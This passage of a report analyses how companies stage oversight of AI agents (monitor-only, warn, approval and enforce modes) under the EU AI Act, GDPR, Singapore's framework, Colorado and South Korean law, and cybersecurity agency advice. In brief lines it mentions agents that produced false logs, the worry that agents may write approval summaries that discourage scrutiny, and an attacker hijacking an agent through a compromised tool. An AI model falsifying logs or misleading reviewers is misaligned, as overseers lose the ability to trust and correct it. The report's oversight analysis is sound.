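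A company can also leave its agents out of its policies by accident. An existing policy that applies to named users or groups doesn't cover an agent until someone adds the agent to it. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, an agent can run for months without any policy, and nothing alerts the company. Purview can't apply DLP to some other agents, including those in ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. For those agents, Microsoft advises companies to rely mainly on detection and accept the remaining risk. So some companies that only log what their agents do may be using a product that can't block it.

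### Is there evidence for the recommended order?

Microsoft recommends simulating a policy, adjusting it, showing policy tips to a small group and then enforcing it. Airia, which sells software for managing agents, recommends a different sequence in *From Monitoring to Enforcement* (2026). In the "monitor" stage, a company using agents logs every tool call without restricting any. In "soft enforce", it writes rules based on what it saw and logs breaches without blocking them. In "full enforce", it blocks calls that break the rules.

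Despite its name, soft enforcement only monitors, as do Microsoft's simulation and Amazon's log-only setting. Airia's sequence has no stage in which anyone gets a warning. Both suppliers reasonably argue that early blocking interrupts legitimate work, but neither gives data comparing its sequence with another.

The timing has even less support. Airia says monitoring should last until usage is stable, which may take days or weeks. In its example, a purchasing agent goes through two weeks of monitoring and one of soft enforcement before the rules start to block actions. During the third week, the company learns that month-end work needs a database table that the rules would have blocked. Airia presents this as a success, but it depends on the test overlapping with month-end. If the work happens on one day a month and the test starts on a random day, a week of soft enforcement would catch it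 about 23% of the time, and a 15-day simulation in Purview would catch it half the time.

The example also shows that companies can't work out every limit from logs. The agent had been asking for approval of transactions above 10,000 dollars, but the company set the limit at 5,000. The lower limit may be wise, but choosing it is a decision about how much risk to accept.

Companies may be able to enforce some rules without monitoring first. Nuro's engineers block recursive deletion outright, and a company would learn little from allowing an agent to delete whole folders during three weeks of monitoring. Monitoring first makes more sense for rules with many legitimate exceptions.

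A company with many similar teams could test whether it helps to log breaches of a new rule before enforcing it. It could pick half the teams at random to enforce the rule immediately, while the others only log breaches for the first month. After three months, it could compare how many harmful actions got through in each group, how many legitimate tasks failed and how many teams had switched the rule off.

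## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The companies in these surveys could mostly decide for themselves how closely to supervise their agents. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will limit that freedom for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. People must be able to oversee such a system while it is in use, and the system must be able to keep logs. The Act doesn't mention monitor-only, warn or enforce modes, so companies will have to work out which of these modes meet its requirements.

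Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers, as defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

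### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list is exhaustive and covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. It includes screening job applicants, but not refunding customers or writing software. The oversight rules would therefore not normally apply to the online shop's agent or an ordinary coding agent, however much damage they could do.

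Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), putting a human in the loop does not change whether a system is high-risk, because the classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters make the final decision and can ignore the ranking. The duty of human oversight follows from the high-risk classification, so a company can't avoid that classification by showing that it already has a reviewer.

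A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents to another format
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

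Human involvement can help show that a task is this limited, but adding a reviewer is not enough. A system that recommends what to do in a particular case is doing more than preparatory work. The exemption also doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. An agent that judges how well applicants suit a job is profiling them.

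The draft gives many examples from hiring:

| Hiring tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters, who can override it | High-risk |
| Scores answers in an online test to decide who gets an interview | High-risk |
| Gives applicants a risk score based on background checks | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people |
| Checks an applicant's professional membership against an official register | Exempt |
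| Proposes interview times | Exempt |
| Helps job seekers improve their own CVs | Not a listed use |

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't exempt it from the high-risk rules. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third books interviews with the best matches. The first and third might be exempt on their own, but the Commission would assess all three as one system because their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

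The draft is less clear about an agent that only works alongside a high-risk one. A component can stay exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. A calendar agent that books whichever applicants a recruiter names would seem to qualify. But another paragraph denies the exemption to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring that they affect the decision. The final version should settle which reading is right.

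General-purpose agents raise a different problem, because the same agent can issue refunds one day and shortlist job applicants the next. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. If the provider has properly excluded such uses, a customer that has the agent screen applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties, even if all it did was write a new prompt.

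### Draft guidelines and later deadlines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed the guidelines as a draft, with the consultation ending on 23 July 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The privacy software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

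The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but it left the articles on logging, human oversight and deployers' duties unchanged.

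Systems already on the market by those dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could matter a great deal for agents, because their suppliers often replace the underlying model. Replacing the model seems to be a significant change and rewording a prompt probably isn't, but the Regulation sets no threshold between them. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch agents before the deadline and then delay improving them.

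One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk AI has appeared, on quality management. The others are still in development, including the draft prEN 18229-1, which is meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Until that standard is finished, providers must interpret the Act's general wording on human oversight themselves.

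### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the main rule on oversight, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A classifier like the one in Claude Code could therefore help the person overseeing a system but not replace that person. The paragraph doesn't require anyone to watch continuously, but a company that checked its logs only once a year would struggle to show that it was overseeing the system during use.

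The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. Many of the rules that companies write for agents protect the company instead. For example, a cap on what an agent can spend on job advertisements may be sensible, but it does little to protect applicants from discrimination.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it works. An agent that acts alone should get stronger oversight than one that only drafts recommendations, but paragraph 3 doesn't specify how much stronger. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a button for confirming each rejection. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter review every shortlist.

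Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

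Point (b) requires only awareness, and an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve almost everything, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. Point (d) covers reversing an output as well as overriding it, so it allows checks after the agent has acted. Point (e) is harder to apply to an agent than to a machine with an off switch. If someone stops a hiring agent halfway through 1,000 applications, some applicants have a rejection, some have an invitation and the rest have heard nothing. Stopping the agent safely would require a record of which steps it had finished, so that a person could take over.

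Paragraph 5 applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. No other part of Article 14 expressly requires human confirmation before an action, so the legislators probably didn't intend it for every high-risk system. Paragraph 3 could still require it when the risk is high enough.

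### What the deployer must do

Article 14 is mainly about design. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a hiring agent, authority must at least mean that a recruiter can overrule the agent without first persuading a manager. Support should include enough time to read the applications.

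Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so their duty depends on how the provider words its manual. If the manual requires daily checks of rejections, those checks become a legal duty, but if it only recommends regular checks, the deployer has much more freedom and applicants have much less protection.

The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The article sets no deadline in hours or days for suspending use, but a deployer could set its own, as OpenAI has for serious alerts. It would also need people who can do the work by hand, or it would be reluctant to suspend an agent when a thousand applications are waiting.

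Some failures of a hiring agent would count as serious incidents, which deployers must report immediately. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and major damage. An agent that turned down women because of their sex could therefore cause a serious incident even if no one was injured and no software failed.

Deployers must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. This is fair and gives deployers another way to discover mistakes. An applicant who knows software was involved may question a strange rejection that no monitor flagged, much as Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

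### What the logs are for

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help people identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial change to the system, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in operation.

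Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find one of its incidents. However, data protection law limits how long a company may keep applicants' personal data.

Companies can also have logs without being able to use them, as the survey for Cequence showed. A company might have all the necessary data and still be unable to explain a rejection to the applicant.

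Ordinary logs may also record little about the overseer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from how people exercise oversight. If a log shows only that a recruiter approved a rejection at 10:02, an investigator can't tell whether the recruiter read the application. It would help to record what was on the screen, how long the recruiter spent and whether they changed anything. Such records would also track staff closely, the surveillance problem Mitchell and colleagues raised about measuring reviewers.

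### A hiring agent in each mode

Suppose a hospital promises an interview to every applicant who has a valid nursing licence. Its agent reads 1,000 applications, invites 400 people and decides to reject the other 600. The agent may not reject anyone with a valid licence, and software enforces this rule by checking each applicant's licence number against the official register. The software flags 40 of the 600 rejections. Most of these 40 applicants are women whose licences are under an earlier surname, so the agent thought the licences belonged to somebody else.

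In monitor-only mode, all 40 receive a rejection, and the software logs 40 breaches. A recruiter who reads the log the next morning can apologise and invite them. The hospital has then detected the error and reversed the output, both of which appear in paragraph 4. If the recruiter reads the log a month later, the jobs may be gone.

In warn mode, a recruiter gets an alert and has, say, ten minutes to cancel each email. This satisfies the Act only if a recruiter is there to respond. A warning to the agent might prevent some mistakes, but it isn't human oversight, because no person takes part.

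An approval prompt holds the 40 emails until a recruiter decides. This fits Article 14 well, and 40 cases are few enough to read properly. If the hospital required approval for all 600 rejections, a recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need 30 hours. A recruiter with only one afternoon would approve most of them unread, so the prompt would provide no real oversight.

In enforce mode, the software refuses to send the 40 rejections. It also has to pass the nurses' applications to someone who can issue the invitations, because an applicant who never gets an answer is no better off than one who gets a rejection. The software needs an override in case the register is wrong, since paragraph 4 requires that people be able to overrule the system.

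None of the modes deals with mistakes that the rule misses. Suppose that five of the other 560 rejections are also wrong because the applicants mistyped their licence numbers. A recruiter who read 56 of those rejections at random would have only about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). To detect the "unexpected performance" mentioned in paragraph 4, the hospital also needs other methods, such as investigating complaints and comparing rejection rates between groups of applicants.

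### When monitoring is enough

The Act's wording can be read to allow monitor-only mode if a competent person can stop the agent and reverse its actions before their effects become final. At OpenAI and Anthropic, whether monitoring could prevent harm also depended on intervening before that point.

For a rejected nurse, that limit is hard to know. Time runs out when the hospital fills the last job or when the nurse accepts another offer because of the rejection. Some applicants won't come back even if the hospital apologizes. The hospital could avoid most of these problems by holding rejections overnight and checking the log before sending them, as the online shop could with refunds.

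Other actions cause harm before anyone can intervene. Suppose the agent emails an applicant's current manager to ask for a reference. The manager now knows that the applicant is looking for another job, and the hospital cannot undo that. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce harm, but a log would only record the breach. Monitor-only mode would almost certainly be inadequate here, and the hospital should either block such emails or hold them for approval.

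| What the agent does | Can the hospital undo it? | Mode that would probably be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications into folders | Yes | Monitor-only |
| Rejects an applicant while jobs are still open | Mostly, if a recruiter notices in time | Monitor-only with daily checks, or approval |
| Rejects an applicant just before the last job goes | Rarely | Approval |
| Contacts an applicant's current employer | No | Approval or enforce |

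The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the rules have not yet taken effect and no court has applied them. Other laws may require more. The European Commission says that systems can be subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whatever their status under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A hospital that let its agent reject people and only checked the log afterwards could break that rule even if its oversight satisfied the AI Act.

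### Testing an agent on real applicants

Companies that want to introduce an agent in stages may need to test it on real cases before it meets all these requirements. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. It originally covered only Annex III systems, but the European Union has now extended it to AI in many regulated products.

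Only a provider or prospective provider can run such a test, alone or with deployers, and only before the system goes on the market or into service. A hospital that had built its own agent would qualify, but one that had bought a finished agent could not use Article 60 to postpone its duties as a deployer.

Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world, similar to those for a medical trial (original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*). The provider needs a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants and monitoring, and must get approval from the authorities. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A test may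 last only as long as necessary, up to six months, though the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

These conditions suit a trial in which the agent has no effect at first. The hospital's recruiters could decide on every application as usual and compare their decisions with the agent's. They could later let the agent send invitations, because a recruiter can add an applicant the agent left out. Letting it contact current employers would fail the reversibility test, even if it had made no mistakes in the first five months.

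The hospital may also learn less from a trial under Article 60 than it hopes. Applicants who fear that software will treat them unfairly may refuse to take part, and they may be the people it treats worst. Serious mistakes can be too rare to appear in six months. If 600 applicants take part and the agent makes no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to Amazon's log-only tests.

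Article 60 covers trials of an agent but gives no special permission to test a rule on an agent already in use. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital can still run a new rule in monitor-only mode, but it can't treat that rule as its safeguard while the rule blocks nothing. If a recruiter currently approves every message to an outside employer, the hospital should keep that step until the new rule replaces it.

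### Do these rules suit agents?

Legal scholars disagree about how well the Act deals with systems that take many steps on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the deployer's duties are largely passive and that Article 14 rests on unrealistic assumptions about what overseers can do.

The criticism of the deployer's duties is mostly fair. Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and inform others. They must stop the system only once they have reason to suspect a risk, and they don't have to decide in advance which tool calls the agent may make. The provider's instructions could fill this gap, because deployers must follow them. If the instructions require a person to approve every message to an outside employer, the deployer has a specific duty to arrange that approval. But a provider that wants to sell an easy-to-use product has little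 reason to write such instructions.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand and monitor a system. That is reasonable for a narrow agent like the hospital's, which takes a few similar steps for each applicant that a trained recruiter can understand. It is much less reasonable when hundreds of agents work together, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or when one agent works for days.

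*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for real-time intervention before high-impact actions. This is right for the email to the current employer, which no later check can undo. It works less well for discrimination, which often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. A recruiter who sees one application at a time might see each of the 40 rejected nurses as an ordinary case. The hospital therefore needs to analyse its logs even if a person approves every important action.

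*Anticipatory Human Oversight* proposes that people set limits before the agent starts, which Baum and Laux describe as one way of being on the loop. But it is hard to foresee what the agent might do. Anthropic's instructions to Claude, for example, didn't cover a false murder tip. A list of permitted actions is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, since anything nobody thought of stays blocked.

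The last two proposals work better together. Limits set in advance can stop the agent from doing things it never needs to do, and can identify the few actions that deserve a person's attention. Without such limits, people intervening in real time would soon face a stream of approval prompts. Under Article 14, oversight measures must match the risk, which permits this combination but doesn't clearly require it. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could specify which kinds of action need a check beforehand.

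The legal scholar Melanie Fink worries that overseers may be blamed for failures they could not prevent. The Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual recruiter. But the recruiter's name is on the approval, and when something goes wrong, an employer may find it easier to discipline that person than to admit that it gave them one afternoon to review 600 applications.

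The requirement to give overseers authority and support offers some protection, if regulators take it seriously. They could ask how many cases each overseer handled, how much time they had and whether anyone had ever overruled the agent without getting into trouble. The more detailed logs proposed in *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* could help answer those questions. They might show that a recruiter was careless, or that the employer had made careful review impossible.

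## Singapore's framework for agents and binding rules elsewhere

The EU AI Act covers AI in general, so companies have to work out for themselves how it applies to agents. Singapore's government has written guidance specifically for agents. The digital ministry (MDDI) announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and called it the first of its kind. IMDA, the country's communications and media regulator, wrote the guidance. The current text, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes the revisions IMDA made in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

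Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

### The four parts

The framework asks organisations to:

- assess the risks of an agent in advance and limit what it can do
- make particular people accountable for it, and give them a real chance to oversee it
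- build in technical controls, test the agent, release it gradually and keep monitoring it
- tell users what the agent can do, and train those who work with it.

IMDA judges the risk of a task by how much damage an error could do and how likely an error is. The damage depends on whether the agent can see sensitive data, change records as well as read them, and take irreversible actions. Errors are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads untrusted material such as web pages.

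IMDA generally prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against that ceiling and the director's other limits, and blocks anything outside them.

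### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that users have asked to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

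If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should refuse it.

Read literally, this list would require the online shop to approve every refund, even a five-dollar one, because a refund is a payment. Elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop could keep its 500-dollar cap. The framework doesn't explain how to choose the amount.

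Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, shows one way to draw the lines. It scored each type of IT support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---:|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with a reviewer auditing a sample later |
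| 30% | Repairing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releasing new code | Nothing |

The tiers correspond roughly to monitor-only mode, an approval prompt and enforce mode. Actions can be sorted into the wrong tier, though. Dayos, for example, treats password resets as fully reversible. The company can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the new one to an impostor, the company can't take back what the impostor has read.

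### What IMDA recommends against automation bias

IMDA warns that people are especially likely to trust a system too much when it has been reliable in the past. It therefore advises organisations to audit their reviewers as well as their agents. A reviewer who almost never rejects or changes an action, or who answers very quickly, may be approving without looking. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

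These measures take little extra work because the software already records the answers and times. But a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent performs well, the same ambiguity that Weber and Taneja noted in their correction rate. Comparing reviewers won't expose a problem if they all approve everything. Planted errors would show whether reviewers are checking, but the framework's suggested audits don't include them.

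IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, and to state the risk. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. This helps developers who can't read the command. But the explanation may also be a weak point, since Mitchell and colleagues fear that agents will learn to write summaries that discourage scrutiny. IMDA suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before approving or rejecting high-risk actions.

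### Gradual rollout and monitoring

Because tests can't cover everything an agent will meet, IMDA recommends releasing it in stages. An organisation can start with trained users, a few trusted tools or low-risk internal systems.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did all three with its coding agents. In October 2025, it gave two of them to its own staff only. It kept the agents away from critical infrastructure and barred them from connecting to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved connections, and had testers attack its safeguards. It added Claude Code in April 2026. When IMDA revised the framework, GovTech was beginning to extend the agents to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

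GovTech first blocked MCP completely, then relaxed the block once it had better controls, which is the reverse of the order in Amazon's log-only testing. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, likewise plans to put software in place to enforce its rules before it allows the highest levels of autonomy. Starting with a block makes sense for a new capability because no existing work depends on it.

The framework gives no measure of when an agent is ready for the next stage, and the GovTech case study includes no figures on errors or incidents. Another organisation can therefore copy the order of the stages, but it has to decide for itself when to move an agent from one to the next.

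IMDA recommends deciding in advance what each type of alert should trigger after an agent is released. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might stop the agent until a person has looked at it. IMDA also recommends protecting logs of failures from deletion and reviewing changes to the agent according to their risk. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, but switching to a new model may need a full review.

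Singapore is still adding to this advice. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is strengthening its frameworks as agents become more autonomous. A week later, the government released a starter kit for testing agents, covering the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026).

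### An agent that refuses loans

Binding laws differ in when they require a person to be involved. A law may require someone to decide before the agent acts, let the affected person contest the result afterwards, or only require someone to supervise the system.

Suppose a lender's agent reads 1,000 applications and wants to refuse 300. The lender's rule is that the agent may not refuse a loan by itself:

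- In monitor-only mode, all 300 refusals go out and the software logs them.
- In warn mode, a loan officer has ten minutes to cancel each one.
- With an approval prompt, each refusal waits for the officer's answer.
- In enforce mode, the agent can't refuse anyone, and the officer decides all 300 cases.

Under Singapore's framework, a loan refusal would probably count as a high-stakes decision that needs approval. In one of the framework's case studies, an agent at Bank of Singapore drafts memos on where customers' wealth came from, but people check its work and it makes no credit decisions.

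### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

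The Court disagreed. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the evidence was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also considered OQ's rights. If producing the score weren't a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

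Bristows adds that the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects. Unless an exception applies, the lender therefore can't use monitor-only mode for refusals. Warn mode is probably unlawful too, because if the officer is away, the refusal goes out without a human decision.

A lender that uses an approval prompt complies only if the officer actually makes the decision. The SCHUFA case involved two companies, and a court might treat a single lender differently because the lender can explain its own agent's output. But an officer who approves all 300 refusals without reading them adds nothing to the automated decision. Enforce mode has the same weakness if the agent also gives the officer a score and the officer almost always follows it.

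The rejection rate that IMDA recommends tracking could therefore become legal evidence. If the officer overrules the agent in two of 300 cases, the lender will need other evidence that a person decided the rest, such as notes on each application or results from planted cases.

Under Article 22's three exceptions, a lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. The exceptions make monitor-only mode possible, but a lender whose staff could easily decide the cases may struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording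 Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use, so lenders should check which version is in force.

These requirements apply to every refusal, whether or not an internal rule flags it. If the lender's software asks for human approval only when an applicant has a high income, and 15 of the 300 refused applicants do, the other 285 refusals are still fully automated.

### Colorado

Colorado gives applicants a right to human review after a refusal. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a law that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

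The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including decisions about loans. A lender that uses such a tool must tell applicants. If it refuses an applicant, it must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

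The law defines that review in more detail than Article 22 defines human intervention. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant available evidence, and must understand the main factors behind the tool's output. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". This last rule directly addresses automation bias, although a lender would still need a way to check whether its reviewers comply.

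All four modes are lawful in Colorado if the lender gives the notices and offers the review. These duties apply whenever the agent's recommendation materially affects the outcome, even if there is an approval prompt. An agent that only summarises applications, without scoring or recommending, may fall outside the law.

Review on request takes the lender much less staff time. At ten minutes per case, an officer needs 50 hours to decide all 300 refusals, but only five to review the 30 applicants who might ask. But most mistakes may go uncorrected. Suppose 12 of the 300 refusals are wrong and one applicant in ten asks for review. If wrongly refused applicants ask at the same rate as everyone else, only about one of the 12 gets a second look. If three in ten of them ask, about four do.

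Approval in advance isn't necessarily better than later review. An officer who caught errors at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than two of the 12 wrong refusals. A reviewer who hears from the applicant also has information that an officer checking the agent's work may lack, such as a payslip the agent misread.

The bigger drawback of later review is delay. The lender has 30 days to explain a refusal, but the section on human review sets no deadline for the review. An applicant who needs the money to buy a house may win the review after the seller has found another buyer. The state's attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027, which could include a deadline for reviews.

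Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and applicants can't sue, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC adds that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt, so a lender would first have to check whether the law covers it.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework. As enacted, the Act lists loan screening among the uses that can make an AI system "high-impact". Companies that provide high-impact systems must manage their risks, explain their results as far as is technically feasible, and arrange for people to manage and supervise the systems. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

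The duty is to supervise the system, and the Act doesn't expressly require a person to approve each refusal. Monitor-only mode could therefore be enough if someone reads the logs and can correct the agent.

### How the rules compare

The table applies each set of rules to the loan agent. The entries are interpretations, and courts could disagree with them:

| | Monitor-only | Warn | Approval prompt | Enforce |
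|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (voluntary) | Against the advice | Against the advice | Fits the advice | Fits the advice |
| GDPR, no exception | No | Probably not | If the officer really decides | If the officer really decides |
| GDPR, contract or consent exception | If applicants can contest | If applicants can contest | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Probably, with active supervision | Probably, with active supervision | Yes | Yes |
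| Colorado, from 2027 | With notices and later review | With notices and later review | With notices and later review | With notices and later review, if the agent influences the officer |

The differences also affect how a lender can introduce the agent. In Colorado, it could let the agent refuse real applicants from the first day and study the logs. In the EU, unless an exception applied, it would have to start with officers making every decision and compare their answers with the agent's.

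### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

The most direct official advice on staged deployment comes from cybersecurity agencies. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

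The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence step by step. At each step, the organisation should evaluate the agent and decide whether to give it more freedom or take some away. Planning for both is useful because an organisation that depends on an agent may find it hard to restrict it after a failure. The organisation should keep earlier versions of the agent so that it can return to one that behaved well.

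Like Singapore's framework, this advice is to give an agent more freedom gradually. The agencies recommend hard limits from deployment onward and don't suggest a period in which breaches are only logged. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the problem to a person. It should need approval before any high-impact action, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact.

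One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why they don't rely on logs alone. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action. A limit on the agent's access would have reduced the damage even if nobody noticed the attack.

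Logs can also be false, as the investigation of OpenAI's agents found. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, requiring a person to approve any deletion of log entries, and using several independent monitors to check agents' reports against the system's records.

Like Singapore's framework, the guidance gives no error rate, number of tasks or length of time that would justify the next step. For now, it advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A lender that followed this advice would not let an agent refuse loans, even in Colorado, where the law would allow it.
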